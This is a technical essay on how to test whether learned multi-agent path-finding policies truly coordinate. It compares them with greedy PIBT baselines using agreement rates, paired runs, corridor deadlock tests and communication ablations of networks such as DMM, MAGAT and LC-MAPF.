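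The tester should measure agreement on the policy's logged proposals rather than on the executed actions. *PRIMAL3* warns that the actions agents carry out after PIBT shielding may depend little on the policy and heavily on heuristics or random tie-breaking. Comparing those actions with the greedy rule's would partly compare PIBT with itself.

Saving all five probabilities allows a finer measure, the total probability that the policy gives to the greedy set. For the partly trained network in the three-agent example, that total is 0.90 for Red, 0.30 for Green and 0.80 for Blue. This measure would show when a policy with sampled ordering often departs from the greedy rule even though its most probable action is greedy almost everywhere.

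As in the override log, the main figures should exclude agents resting on their goals. But cases in which the expert moves an agent off its goal should be counted separately, because SSIL's most common failure was an agent resting on its goal and blocking another.

Veerapaneni and colleagues suggest that such an agent may have made its mistake earlier, by entering its goal too soon. EECBS can make the agent wait out of the way until the other agent has passed. The greedy rule never makes an agent wait when it could move closer to its goal, so steps where EECBS holds an agent back just before its goal are a good place to look for learned coordination.

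Agreement rates, like override rates, need a breakdown by the number of other agents within two moves. When no agent is near, a departure from the greedy rule is probably an error or sampling noise, although it may also avoid a jam further away. If a policy departs in 4% of decisions when alone and 5% in a crowd, its departures are mostly unrelated to the agents nearby. Rates of 4% and 25% could mean that the policy responds to other agents, but they wouldn't prove it, since crowds form in corridors and the policy may behave differently there for other reasons.

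Results need to be broken down by map shape. Yang and colleagues found that with MAPF-World, 92% of agents reached their goals on open maps but only 45% did on maps with narrow corridors. Agents with close neighbours also succeeded less often, but success did not fall steadily as congestion rose. The model predicted next actions correctly 75% of the time for agents that finished and 66% for those that did not. Bad predictions may have caused some failures, but the unfinished agents were probably also in harder-to-predict situations.

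### Telling useful departures from mistakes

A policy can depart from the greedy rule because it has learned to make way for other agents or because it has learned badly, and even a random policy departs often. To find out whether a departure helps, a tester can run the system twice from the same state, once with the departure and once with the greedy choice, and compare the results.

In the three-agent example, Red has the highest priority and ties favour empty cells. In one run, all agents follow the greedy rule throughout. In the other, Green ranks b2 first in the opening step, and all agents follow the greedy rule after that. The cost of each run is the number of steps the agents have used so far plus their remaining cost-to-go.

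| Steps simulated | All greedy | Green steps down first | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

After one step, Green's departure from the greedy rule appears to achieve nothing. After three, the run with the departure has finished with the optimal cost of 8, while Green and Blue are deadlocked in the greedy run, and the gap in cost grows by two with every further step. The simulation therefore has to run long enough for the benefit of a departure to show. If Blue were not in the dead end, the same move by Green would be a mistake, because Green would need three steps to reach c1 instead of one.

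*GuardPIBT* uses paired runs like these to train its gate, a network that predicts which changes to PIBT's action order to let through. Another network proposes the changes. For each group of nearby agents, the program runs PIBT for 32 steps with the normal order, and again with the proposed changes active for the first eight steps. Both runs use the same random numbers for priorities. A score combines path costs, remaining distances, waiting and congestion, with a bonus for agents that finish. If the changed run scores better, the program labels the group's changes as helpful, and the gate learns from these labels.

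It makes sense to test departures from the greedy rule as a group, because one agent's departure may help only if its neighbours also change their plans. But a group of departures can improve the result overall even if one of them is harmful, so a tester who wants to judge single decisions should also test some departures separately.

In a 3D warehouse with 10,000 agents, removing the gate raised the average cost per agent from 3,739 to 3,772, about 1%. Allowing the changes that the gate would have rejected therefore did little harm overall. The experiment doesn't show how much the accepted changes helped, because it has no run with plain PIBT. That run would be easy to add, since setting the network's adjustments to zero in GuardPIBT gives exactly the PIBT baseline.

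In an evaluation, the same method gives the share of departures from the greedy rule that help and their average benefit. These figures are more informative than a departure rate, and they don't depend on which of several equally good plans an expert chose.

### Letting the network break ties

In another test, PIBT keeps the greedy order and the network chooses only between actions that lead to the same cost-to-go, so it cannot depart from the greedy rule. Any improvement over random tie-breaking must then come from better choices among equally short paths, not from finding the way to the goal.

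Ties are common on open maps. On an empty grid, an agent that starts ten rows and ten columns from its goal and breaks ties at random has two greedy moves in about 16 of its 20 steps. Ties are much rarer in mazes, so a network could contribute little in this test there, however well it coordinates.

Veerapaneni and colleagues ran the test with MAGAT on their map with 10% random obstacles. When MAGAT broke the ties, the solution cost was about 10% lower than for LaCAM with random tie-breaking. It was also about 5% lower than for a LaCAM version that prefers cells without other agents, and this second gap grew with the number of agents. LaCAM searches over whole sequences of moves, while the version with MAGAT planned only one step at a time.

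The team concludes that MAGAT has learned something more nuanced than a simple rule for avoiding collisions. The result shows that its preferences contain useful information beyond the greedy ranking and the positions of occupied cells. That information may concern where other agents are heading, or it may reflect a fixed tendency, such as keeping to open areas, which would ease congestion even if the network used no information about neighbouring agents.

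PIBT is a better-matched comparison because both methods plan one step at a time. The figures are in the results table of Veerapaneni's thesis. Costs are averages per agent, calculated as before.

| Agents | PIBT success | Success with MAGAT breaking ties | PIBT cost | Cost with MAGAT breaking ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 25.9 | 22.7 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 28.4 | 25.0 |
| 200 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 34.5 | – |
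| 300 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 40.5 | – |

With 50 and 100 agents, MAGAT's tie-breaking makes paths about 12% shorter in the runs that succeed. With 200 agents, however, the success rate is half of PIBT's. This may be because the network breaks the same tie the same way each time, which removes the randomness that helps PIBT escape from loops. Sampling the tied actions in proportion to the network's probabilities would test this. The two methods also had different limits, as in the rest of that experiment.

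When MAGAT ranks all the actions itself, its paths average 23.5 steps with 50 agents and 27.2 with 100, which is longer than when it only breaks ties in the greedy order. Its departures from that order therefore seem to lengthen paths on average, though some of the difference may come from sampling, which was used when MAGAT ranked the actions but not when it broke ties.

The small network without communication gained much less. Inside LaCAM, its tie-breaking lowered costs by 1% to about 4%, and the hand-written rule did better. Yet the small network and MAGAT had the same success rate with CS-PIBT and 200 agents, so the difference between them was visible in the tie-break test but not in this success rate.

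Avoiding occupied cells is a fairly weak rule, so a new test should also compare the network's choices with those made by Okumura and Nagai's tie-breakers, hindrance and regret.

### Spoiling the distances

The earlier test with slightly wrong distances is also relevant to what MAGAT has learned. Errors of up to 10% in the cost-to-go made PIBT fail completely but did not affect MAGAT, which does not use it.

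PIBT is more likely to misjudge waiting as better than moving when an agent is far from its goal. With errors of up to 10%, an agent within 10 steps of its goal never prefers waiting to moving nearer. Waiting looks better than a given nearer cell about 13% of the time at a distance of 20, and about 41% of the time at a distance of 100. If the errors stay the same throughout a run, an agent can get stuck in a cell that looks nearer to its goal than all the cells around it, and one stuck agent is enough to fail an instance.

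The test rules out that MAGAT copies a greedy ranking from a distance map in its input. MAGAT could still have learned its own approximation of the greedy rule from the obstacles and the direction of the goal. PIBT's failure is not evidence that MAGAT coordinates either, because even a single agent following the spoiled distances would get lost.

For a policy that does receive the cost-to-go, the tester gives the same spoiled distances to the policy and to the greedy rule, then measures how often the policy's choices agree with the spoiled greedy set and with the true one. If its choices follow the spoiled set, the policy relies on comparing neighbouring distances, much as PIBT does. If they stay close to the true set, it probably uses the wider map to correct the errors, which would make it more robust at navigation but not necessarily better at coordination.

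### Retraining on greedy labels

The tests so far use a finished policy. Retraining can show whether the policy learned anything from the expert that it could not have learned from a greedy rule. The tester trains a second copy of the network with the same inputs, instances and amount of data, but with labels from PIBT instead of the expert, then runs both copies with the same shield.

A PIBT label can be either the greedy first choice, with ties broken at random, or the action PIBT carries out, which includes pushes that depend on priorities the network may not be able to observe. The first choices are the better control for whether a policy has learned more than the greedy rule. Comparing the policy with the executed actions shows whether it has learned more than PIBT's behaviour.

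The possible results have different meanings:

- If both copies have similar scores, costs and departures, the stronger expert has added nothing that these measures can detect.
- If the copy trained on the stronger expert does better, especially where that expert departs from the greedy rule, the network has learned something from those departures.
- If the copy trained on greedy labels does worse than PIBT itself, the network cannot reproduce even the greedy ranking reliably. A weak result with the stronger expert may then be due to the network or its inputs.

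No published path-finding study appears to include this control. The closest case is RAILGUN, a network that assigns an action to every cell of the map instead of to each agent. Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained it on solutions from the first version of LaCAM, which uses PIBT to generate moves. They used 180 mazes with 127 instances each. The network's inputs included the direction in which the cost-to-go falls.

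RAILGUN outperformed most other learned methods, but its solutions were considerably less efficient than those of a later LaCAM version. Tang and colleagues expected this because the LaCAM version that supplied the training labels was not designed to find the most efficient solutions. Their explanation is plausible, but without training a second copy on a better expert, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the labels rather than the network.

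*Motion Policy Networks* (2022) varied the expert used to train a network that controls a robot arm. One copy of the network learned from 6.54 million demonstrations by a "global" planner, and another from 3.27 million by a "hybrid" planner. On problems the global planner could solve, the copy trained on its demonstrations reached the target more often than the hybrid-trained copy (97.94% against 87.72%) but also collided more often (21.94% against 11%). On problems both planners could solve, the hybrid-trained copy was better on every measure.

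The choice of expert can change a policy considerably, and which policy looks better can depend on the test problems. The two datasets also differed in size. A path-finding version should use datasets of equal size and test instances chosen without regard to which planner can solve them. Otherwise, the policy that copies the strong expert may seem to coordinate better only because it was trained or tested on easier instances.

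### Removing the greedy-action input

Shortcut learning occurs when a network relies on a cue that predicts the right answer in training without learning the underlying skill. A marker for the greedy action could easily be such a cue, since it agrees with most of the expert's labels. One can test for this by retraining the network without the marker and comparing its success rate, agreement rate and δ with the original's.

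If the success rate and agreement both fall, the original policy relied on the marker. If neither changes, the network probably infers the greedy action from the cost-to-go, so it may be just as greedy. The most encouraging result would be lower agreement with a higher δ and an equal or better score, which would suggest that the marker had made the network less likely to depart from the greedy rule where the expert does.

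In *MAPF-GPT*, removing the greedy action halved the success rate on mazes but changed it by less than two percentage points on random maps. Removing some other inputs improved success. Without the agents' recent actions, it rose from 74.6% to 85.8% on mazes, and without the goals' positions, it rose from 82.0% to 88.4% on city maps. If removing information that seems useful can add 6 to 11 points, a fall of one to three points after removing the greedy action means little, but the 37-point fall on mazes is harder to dismiss.

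The gain from removing recent actions may itself be a case of shortcut learning. Agents often continue in the same direction, so a network can predict many labels by repeating the last action, but doing so would hurt performance in a maze where agents have to stop or turn back. The paper's simpler explanation is that LaCAM, the expert, doesn't rely on the history, so imitating it doesn't require that information.

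In MAPF-World, a second example, the average success rate was 54% without the greedy-action inputs, compared with 78% without the goals or the recent actions. But for two steps out of three, the model fills the greedy-action input with its own predictions of what the agent and its neighbours will do next. Removing the input also removes these predictions, so the lower success rate can't be attributed to the greedy action alone.

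A cleaner version of both experiments would remove only the agent's own marker and keep its neighbours' markers.

Some designs have no separate marker to remove. Suzuki and Okumura's network receives the change in cost-to-go that each action would cause. The greedy actions are those with the lowest values, and removing these values would also remove information the agent needs to find its way.

A quicker check needs no retraining. The tester changes the agent's own marker so that it points to a different action, but keeps the distances correct. If the policy's choice follows the false marker, the policy has been relying on the marker more than on the distances. How often the choice changes with the marker directly measures how much the policy depends on it. The success rate in this test means little, because training never included such contradictions.

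## Building test situations that require coordination

On many benchmark instances, agents do well by stepping towards their goals while a shield resolves the collisions. For clearer evidence of coordination, a tester can build small situations in which this isn't enough. A situation is diagnostic only if the tester has run the matched greedy baseline on it and seen it fail, even if the map looks as though it needs cooperation.

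The greedy rule finds the optimal plan in the three-agent example with some starting priorities, even though the example seems to require teamwork. The greedy baseline should therefore be run on each test situation with many priority orders and random seeds, and it should fail in nearly all of these runs. The noisy greedy rule should be run too. A planner that is guaranteed to find a solution if one exists, such as LaCAM*, should be used to confirm that the situation is solvable.

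The test result also depends on the algorithms used with the greedy rule. Okumura tested planners on six small puzzles, such as "tunnel" and "string". PIBT solved none of them, but LaCAM solved all six using plain PIBT to generate its moves. The puzzles can therefore test whether a policy run with CS-PIBT coordinates, but solving them inside LaCAM is no evidence that the network coordinates.

### PIBT's guarantee and its limits

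PIBT's guarantee helps a tester find suitable maps because it describes where the greedy rule is hard to defeat. Okumura and colleagues prove that every agent reaches its goal at some point if every pair of neighbouring cells lies on a loop of three or more cells. This takes at most the map's diameter (the longest of all shortest paths between two cells) multiplied by the number of agents.

The proof follows the agent with the highest priority. If another agent occupies the cell it needs, that agent has to move, and may push others along in a chain. On a loop, the chain can always move because its last agent can enter the cell that the first one is leaving. The highest-priority agent therefore gets closer to its goal at every step. When it arrives, its priority drops, and the next agent then has the highest priority.

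The guarantee does not ensure that all agents will be on their goals at the same time, which one-shot path-finding requires. Okumura and colleagues found that PIBT often failed with many agents on a small empty map, where every pair of neighbouring cells is on a loop. The time bound can also be much longer than a test. On an empty 32-by-32 grid with 100 agents, the bound is 62 × 100 = 6,200 steps, while most POGEMA tests stop after 128.

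A link between two neighbouring cells is called a bridge if no loop contains both cells, and standard graph software can list all the bridges on a map. An agent pushed across a bridge can't circle back, so PIBT needs an empty cell somewhere on the far side. A passage between two open rooms usually leads to an empty cell, but a dead end has none once it is full.

In the experiments of Okumura and colleagues, PIBT failed on 674 instances of a 32-by-32 map with random obstacles and on 204 instances of a larger game map. Every failure came from reaching the step limit, not from running out of computing time. When a rule-based planner took over after PIBT had brought the agents near their goals, the failures fell to 102 and 0. Most of these failures could therefore be fixed without a neural network.

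### A corridor swap

The next two tests use the same map, a corridor of five cells with one side cell, S, below the middle.

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | open | open | open |
| wall | wall | S | wall | wall |

Agent A has to get from cell 1 to cell 5, and agent B has to get from cell 5 to cell 1. Suppose A has the higher priority.

| Step | A, greedy rule with PIBT | B, greedy rule with PIBT | A, coordinated | B, coordinated |
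|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | S | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

With the greedy ranking, A pushes B back to the end of the corridor and then waits for cell 5, which B can't leave. Both priorities grow by one per step, so A keeps the higher priority and the deadlock is permanent. If B has the higher priority, the same thing happens at the other end. In the coordinated plan, A steps into S, lets B pass and then continues, which gives the optimal sum of costs, 11.

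A policy that solves this situation does something plain PIBT cannot, but a hand-written rule may solve it too. Okumura added a swap rule to PIBT for such cases. When two neighbouring agents need to change places and can reach a cell with at least three exits, one of them reverses its order of preference, backs away from its goal and pulls the other after it. In a warehouse with 500 agents, this rule cut LaCAM's median search from 181,459 iterations to 410, and its median time from 18 seconds to half a second. Showing that a network coordinates better than simple rules therefore also requires comparing it with PIBT plus the swap rule.

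Memory can also break a deadlock. Veerapaneni describes SS-CBS, a planner that looks only one step ahead but uses remembered penalties to get groups of agents out of congestion. It solved small crowded scenarios in which planners that look further ahead deadlocked or ran out of time. DMM's rule against revisiting arrangements is another form of memory. Two agents can occupy the corridor in only 30 ways, so this rule might lead even the greedy ranking to a solution.

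### An agent that arrives too early

In the second test, A again travels from cell 1 to cell 5, but B starts in S and its goal is cell 4.

Under the greedy rule, B goes straight to cell 4 and arrives after two steps. A comes up behind it and pushes it into cell 5. Now each agent is on the other's goal, B has no way out, and A waits in cell 4 forever. This happens with any starting priorities.

In the coordinated solution, B waits in S for two steps. A passes, B follows directly behind, and both arrive at step 4, so the sum of costs is 8. This tests whether B can hold back when its way to the goal is free.

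Adding a sixth cell to the end of the corridor turns the deadlock into an endless cycle. A pushes B through to cell 6 and reaches its goal. B then has the higher priority and pushes A back to cell 3. Each agent is on its goal once every four steps, but the two are never on their goals at the same time. Okumura shows a similar failure of PIBT. This cycle would not arise in lifelong path-finding, where an agent gets a new goal each time it reaches one, so the longer corridor tests only one-shot policies.

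The tester also needs a version in which waiting is wrong. If A's goal is cell 2 instead of cell 5, B should go straight to cell 4, and the greedy rule finds the best plan, with a cost of 3. A policy that always waits in S would pass the first version but waste two steps in this one. B has to decide whether to enter cell 4 before A's movements differ between the two versions, so a network that receives no information about A's goal, either in its own input or through messages, can't make the best choice in both.

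### A bottleneck with opposing flows

In the third test, a passage one cell wide joins two rooms, and ten agents in each room have goals in the other room. Both rooms have enough free space for agents to step aside.

PIBT may well solve this, because a high-priority agent can push oncoming agents back out of the passage, but it may take a long time. *winPIBT* (2019) attributes PIBT's inefficient paths to its local view, which is a serious weakness at a bottleneck. Priorities start in random order and grow at the same rate, so the agent with the next-highest priority is often travelling the other way. It then pushes back all the agents that followed the previous one into the passage.

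Suppose the passage is ten cells long and agents cross it strictly in order of priority. If ten agents from each side are ordered at random, they form, on average, 11 groups of consecutive agents going the same way. If each group needs ten steps for the passage plus one per agent, the total is 11 × 10 + 20 = 130 steps. If all the agents from one room cross before those from the other, the total is 2 × 10 + 20 = 40. PIBT does not follow priority quite this strictly, so the real gap has to be measured by running it. Here the baseline fails if it takes far more steps than a good plan or exceeds a step limit the tester set beforehand.

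A single passage makes a better test than two because each team has to use it in turn, so no fixed direction works. With two passages, a policy could separate the flows by always keeping to the right, without responding to any other agent.

### How SSIL failed at goals and bottlenecks

SSIL's two main failures with CS-PIBT, blocked goals (called target conflicts) and crowded bottlenecks, match the last two tests. The stuck agents often moved back and forth without making progress. Veerapaneni and colleagues give no counts for either failure.

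Neither the extra EECBS solutions from SSIL's own runs nor the image of the other agents' goals fixed the target conflicts. Sampling more positions from failed runs, or from later in each run, made no significant difference either.

EECBS may not have supplied enough useful examples. In Okumura's tests it solved only three of the six small puzzles within 30 seconds, even with a loose limit on solution cost. If it also timed out on the hardest positions from SSIL's runs, the extra data would have lacked the manoeuvres the network needed.

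The goal image may also have covered too small an area. SSIL's other image inputs reach only four cells in each direction. If the goal image had the same size, it would have left out the goal of any blocked agent whose goal was farther away than that. A tester can check this with the early-arrival situation by lengthening the corridor until A's goal is outside B's view. If the policy passes the short version but fails the long one, it lacks information, whereas if it fails both even though it receives A's goal in the short version, it has not learned to use the goal.

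SSIL also decides each step separately, with no memory of earlier ones, which Veerapaneni and colleagues suggest may contribute to the back-and-forth movement. They recommend guidance for bottlenecks, which could raise the score without the network learning to take turns.

### The corridor experiment with DMM

Vyaltsev and colleagues tested DMM in a corridor that also has one side cell. The training data contain just two expert solutions, one for each agent that could step aside. The solutions share a single state in which both are still possible, corresponding to step 1 in the table above, with A in cell 2 and B in cell 4. In that state, either agent may enter the middle cell while the other waits.

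The team trained LC-MAPF, MAGAT+, HMAGAT and DMM on these two solutions alone, for 5,000 iterations each and with five random seeds. They then drew 1,000 joint actions from each trained network at the shared state. These are the average percentages:

| Method | Only A goes | Only B goes | Both wait | Both go | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-MAPF | 24.2 | 25.7 | 22.7 | 27.4 | 49.9 |
| MAGAT+ | 24.9 | 24.6 | 23.5 | 26.9 | 49.5 |
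| HMAGAT | 24.7 | 25.6 | 22.5 | 27.1 | 50.3 |
| DMM | 43.4 | 51.4 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 94.8 |
| DMM, hints phased out | 25.6 | 24.5 | 23.3 | 26.6 | 50.1 |

DMM uses both solutions often, so it has not learned to always pick the same one. The same trained networks reach 99.6% with eight rounds of provisional choices instead of four, and 99.9% with twelve.

During training, DMM often replaces an agent's provisional choice with the expert's action as a hint. The probability of a hint normally falls from 100% to 80% and stays there. In the variant shown in the last row, it falls to zero and the advantage disappears, although the agents still exchange their choices in the same way. The valid share is 68.5% with a final probability of 20%, and 84.5% with 40%.

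A likely reason is that random provisional choices don't indicate which of the two solutions a training example comes from, so responding to them doesn't improve the network's predictions. With hints, a neighbour's provisional "go" reliably means that the expert's label is "wait". The network learns to respond to it, and still does when the neighbour's choice began at random. Exchanging choices is therefore not enough, and training also has to teach the agents to use them.

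### Why half the choices fail

The expert uses each solution half the time, so separate draws from a perfectly trained network give each of the four combinations, including the two invalid ones, probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far these separate draws are from the expert's joint choices. With P for the expert's probabilities and Q for those of the separate draws, and a sum over the two combinations that the expert uses, it is

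Σ P log(P/Q) = ½ log(½ ÷ ¼) + ½ log(½ ÷ ¼) = log 2 ≈ 0.69

This equals one bit, the result of a single coin toss that the two agents would have to share. Vyaltsev and colleagues prove that no set of separate draws comes closer to the expert on this measure, however large the networks. The gap widens if the agents also lack relevant information about each other. Messages can remove that increase, but the one-bit gap remains if each agent makes a separate random choice after the messages end.

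The measured frequencies fit this account closely. LC-MAPF's agent A goes in 24.2 + 27.4 = 51.6% of samples and agent B in 53.1%. The product of the two is 27.4%, the same as the share in which both go. Always taking the most probable action would make things worse. On these averages, "go" is slightly more probable for both agents in all three older methods, so the agents would collide every time.

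The proof concerns imitation of an expert that uses both solutions, so it does not rule out success with separate choices. If A goes with probability p and B with probability q, a valid combination has probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). This equals 1 when p = 1 and q = 0, for example under the convention that the agent travelling right goes first. The agents could learn this convention because one has to go right and the other left. Training on both solutions discourages it, since the loss penalises a network for ignoring half the examples.

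A useful control would be to retrain the three older methods on only one of the solutions. They should then score close to 100%, which would show that the problem lies in the mixed labels as much as in the networks. Separate draws would be limited to 50% only if the two agents had identical observations, and so p = q.

### What PIBT does in the same corridor

The experiment compares joint choices with separate ones. It has no greedy baseline, but the result of adding one can be worked out. At the shared state, both agents greedily choose to enter the middle cell. PIBT gives the cell to the agent with the higher priority and makes the other wait, so it always produces a valid combination. The greedy rule therefore beats DMM on this measure, even though it later deadlocks.

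The next table makes the same comparison over whole runs. The "perfect imitator" has learned the expert's individual probabilities exactly and draws each agent's action separately. After a collision under the naive shield, it tries again with the same probabilities.

| Policy and shield | Valid at the shared state | Result of the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule, naive shield | 0% | deadlock |
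| Greedy rule, PIBT | 100% | deadlock |
| Perfect imitator, naive shield | 50% | solved, 1 step lost on average |
| Perfect imitator, CS-PIBT with sampled ordering | 75% | solved, ⅓ of a step lost on average |

CS-PIBT raises the imitator's share to 75% because it prevents the collision, leaving only the case in which both agents choose to wait.

The share of valid choices at this state does not measure coordination in the sense used here. PIBT and the coordinated plan agree up to step 2 and first differ at step 3, when A has to turn into the side cell. To test coordination, the experiment would have to continue until both agents arrive and include the greedy rule for comparison. The deadlock makes the corridor a good setting for such a test. As it stands, the experiment is strong evidence that DMM solves the problem of incompatible draws, which in this corridor delays a perfect imitator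 by one step on average.

### DMM-3M against LC-MAPF-3M

Many such meetings can happen at once on a larger map, and the lost steps could add up. Vyaltsev and colleagues test this by comparing DMM-3M with LC-MAPF-3M. Both networks have about three million parameters and the same encoder and decoder, communication limits and training data. LC-MAPF-3M draws each agent's final action separately, while DMM-3M refines the choices over several rounds.

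Without CS-PIBT, DMM-3M generally had higher success rates and lower costs on POGEMA's random, maze, warehouse and city maps. The advantage was modest in some settings and pronounced in others, particularly with large teams. This is much better evidence for refinement than a comparison with an unrelated network, and neither system was built to win a particular puzzle on these maps.

The paper's exact figures are for DMM-MICPO-3M, a version with additional reinforcement learning. With 192 agents in the warehouse, it solved 100% of instances and LC-MAPF-3M solved 93.8%. With 256 agents on the city maps, the figures were 92.2% and 80.5%. These gaps of 6.2 and 11.7 percentage points include the effect of the extra training, so they don't measure the benefit of refinement alone.

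Even in the matched comparison, some of DMM-3M's lead could come from steadier individual choices instead of better agreement between agents. DMM's final action is in effect a weighted vote over the actions drawn in its four rounds, with later rounds counting more. Such a vote filters out rare mistakes. If a network drew a bad action 5% of the time, independently in each round, the vote would select that action less than 1% of the time. LC-MAPF draws one action and executes it, without this filtering.

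Filtering alone can't explain the corridor result, because voting separately on a fair coin toss still leaves each agent at 50%. It could still explain the results on the larger maps. Running LC-MAPF-3M with four separate draws and the same weighted vote would settle whether it does, because the agents would get the filtering without any chance to adjust to one another. The greedy rule with the simulator's own wait rule belongs in the same table, since both networks being compared are learned.

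## Testing whether the policy uses information about other agents

A policy can coordinate only if its choices depend on the other agents. To check this, a tester changes the other agents, keeps everything else fixed, and sees whether the policy's output changes. If the output stays the same across many crowded states, the policy is not coordinating, even if it scores well.

A change in the output doesn't confirm coordination on its own, because the reaction may have no effect on the score or may lower it. Confirming coordination also requires comparing scores.

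### Changing the neighbours in a single state

The tester takes a state from one of the policy's runs, picks an agent with another agent nearby and records the first agent's five action probabilities. The tester then makes one of these changes and runs the network again:

- remove the neighbour
- move the neighbour to another free cell
- give the neighbour a different goal

The agent's own cell, its goal and the walls stay as they were.

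Editing the simulated world and rebuilding the observation is safer than editing the observation directly, because one neighbour affects several inputs. In *MAPF-GPT*, ten input tokens describe each visible agent: two for its position, two for its goal, five for its recent actions and one for its greedy action. Changing an agent's goal often changes its greedy action, so a tester who edits only the goal tokens may give the network contradictory information. Removing a neighbour is simpler, because the design fills the places of missing agents with empty tokens and training included many such observations.

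Removing a neighbour can leave some information about it in the policy's other inputs. The agent's recent actions may include a wait that the neighbour caused, and traffic-aware guidance builds other agents' paths into the cost-to-go. The tester should reset these inputs too, or state that they were left unchanged.

The total variation distance measures how much the output changes:

d = ½ Σ |p(a) − p′(a)|

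Here p(a) and p′(a) are the probabilities of action a before and after the change, and the sum runs over the five actions. The distance is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if no action has a nonzero probability both before and after. In the three-agent example, the partly trained network gives Green probabilities of 0.05 for a1, 0.15 for waiting, 0.30 for c1 and 0.50 for b2. Suppose these become 0.03, 0.07, 0.80 and 0.10 when the tester removes Blue. Then d = ½ (0.02 + 0.08 + 0.50 + 0.40) = 0.50, and Green's first choice changes from stepping aside to entering its goal, which is right because no agent has to come out of the dead end any more.

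To check more generally whether the policy responds correctly, the tester needs pairs of states whose best actions are known. The two versions of the early-arrival corridor, which differ only in A's goal, are one such pair.

A useful control is to change an agent that is too far away to affect the network, because the output should then stay exactly the same. If agents exchange messages, that agent may have to be quite far away. In LC-MAPF, messages reach five cells, three of the four message rounds pass on new information, and the first sender can see another five cells, so an agent 20 cells away can influence the decision.

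The test is most informative in states where the policy's decisions matter. *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning* (Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find them. At regular intervals during a run, a fast planner solves the rest of the instance from the current state. A sharp rise in the remaining cost from one point to the next means the policy made the situation worse. The team uses such states to collect better training data, but the same states would suit this test.

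### Hiding the neighbours for a whole run

Testing single states shows whether the policy responds to its neighbours, but showing whether that response affects the score requires a whole run. In that run, the tester removes all other agents from the policy's input at every step. The agents stay on the map, and the shield still resolves their collisions.

The result belongs next to the policy's normal score and the matched greedy baseline's score. If hiding the neighbours makes no difference, information about them contributes nothing to the score under that shield. If the policy still beats the greedy baseline with its neighbours hidden, at least part of its lead comes from something that doesn't require this information, such as keeping to one side of an aisle. If the score drops, the policy depends on the information, but the size of the drop can be misleading, as the LC-MAPF results below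 show.

### Seeing neighbours and receiving messages

A policy can get information about other agents by observing them or by receiving messages from them. MAPF-GPT doesn't use messages, but it can react to the neighbours in its input. Messages can include what a neighbour sees outside the agent's own view, or what the neighbour is likely to do next.

Observations of neighbours and messages from them need separate tests. An agent whose messages are switched off can still see its neighbours, so an unchanged score would not show that the policy ignores them. An agent with a neighbour missing from its view may still get that neighbour's messages. Even with messages, agents may choose incompatible actions if each draws its final action separately.

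### LC-MAPF with fewer rounds of messages

Vyaltsev and colleagues restricted LC-MAPF's messages in three ways. They used the finished network each time, without retraining it and without CS-PIBT.

In LC-MAPF, each agent first compresses its observation into an internal summary. In every round, it combines this summary with its own and its neighbours' latest messages to produce a new message. After the last round, the network turns the result into action probabilities. All agents start with the same message, so an agent receives no information about its neighbours' observations until the second round.

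The network trained with four rounds. Vyaltsev and colleagues then ran it with one to eight rounds on 128 warehouse instances for each number of agents. These are some of the success rates:

| Agents | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.766 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 96 | 0 | 0.094 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
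| 192 | 0 | 0 | 0.742 | 0.938 | 0.938 |

With 32 agents, the success rate rises from 0 with one round to 1.000 with two or more. But the warehouse task itself doesn't require messages, since the 6-million-parameter model in *MAPF-GPT* solved 94.1% of the warehouse instances without them.

A more likely explanation is that stopping after one round cuts the network's computation short. Training scored only the actions produced after the fourth round, so the part of the network that chooses actions never learned to use the output of the first. A run with one agent and one round would test this. If a lone agent also fails to reach its goal, the zeros are weak evidence about coordination.

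The results for more than four rounds of communication also suggest that the network is tuned to its training conditions, because the extra rounds increase collisions. Five rounds cause 21% to 52% more collisions than four, depending on the number of agents, and collisions stay above the four-round level for every number of rounds up to eight.

### Random messages

In the second test, Vyaltsev and colleagues used maps with random obstacles and gave each new message a 20% or 50% chance of being replaced with random numbers.

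| Agents | Success: no noise | 20% | 50% | Collisions: no noise | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 18 | 31 | 81 |
| 48 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 72 | 138 | 301 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 219 | 431 | 821 |

With 32 agents, the success rate stays at 1.00 even when half the messages are random, but collisions rise from 18 to 81 per run. The success rate doesn't reveal this effect because 81 collisions are only about 2.5 per agent, and the 128-step limit leaves plenty of time for the resulting waits. A test of this kind should therefore also report collisions or solution cost, especially when the success rate is close to 100%.

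Random numbers are also worse than no message, because they can mislead the agents that receive them. Each agent also reads its own previous message, so the noise probably damages the information it carries from one round to the next. A gentler test would replace a message with a real one from another run, which would resemble the network's usual inputs but carry the wrong information.

### Fewer neighbours

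The third test limits how many messages an agent reads in each round, starting with its own and then those of its nearest neighbours. These are success rates on mazes:

| Agents | Own message only | 2 messages | 4 messages | 8 messages | 13 messages (normal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

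With 64 agents, success rises from 0.06 when agents read only their own messages to 0.87 with the normal limit. Most of the gain comes from the nearest few neighbours. The last increase, from 0.79 to 0.87, is about as large as the uncertainty in the two figures.

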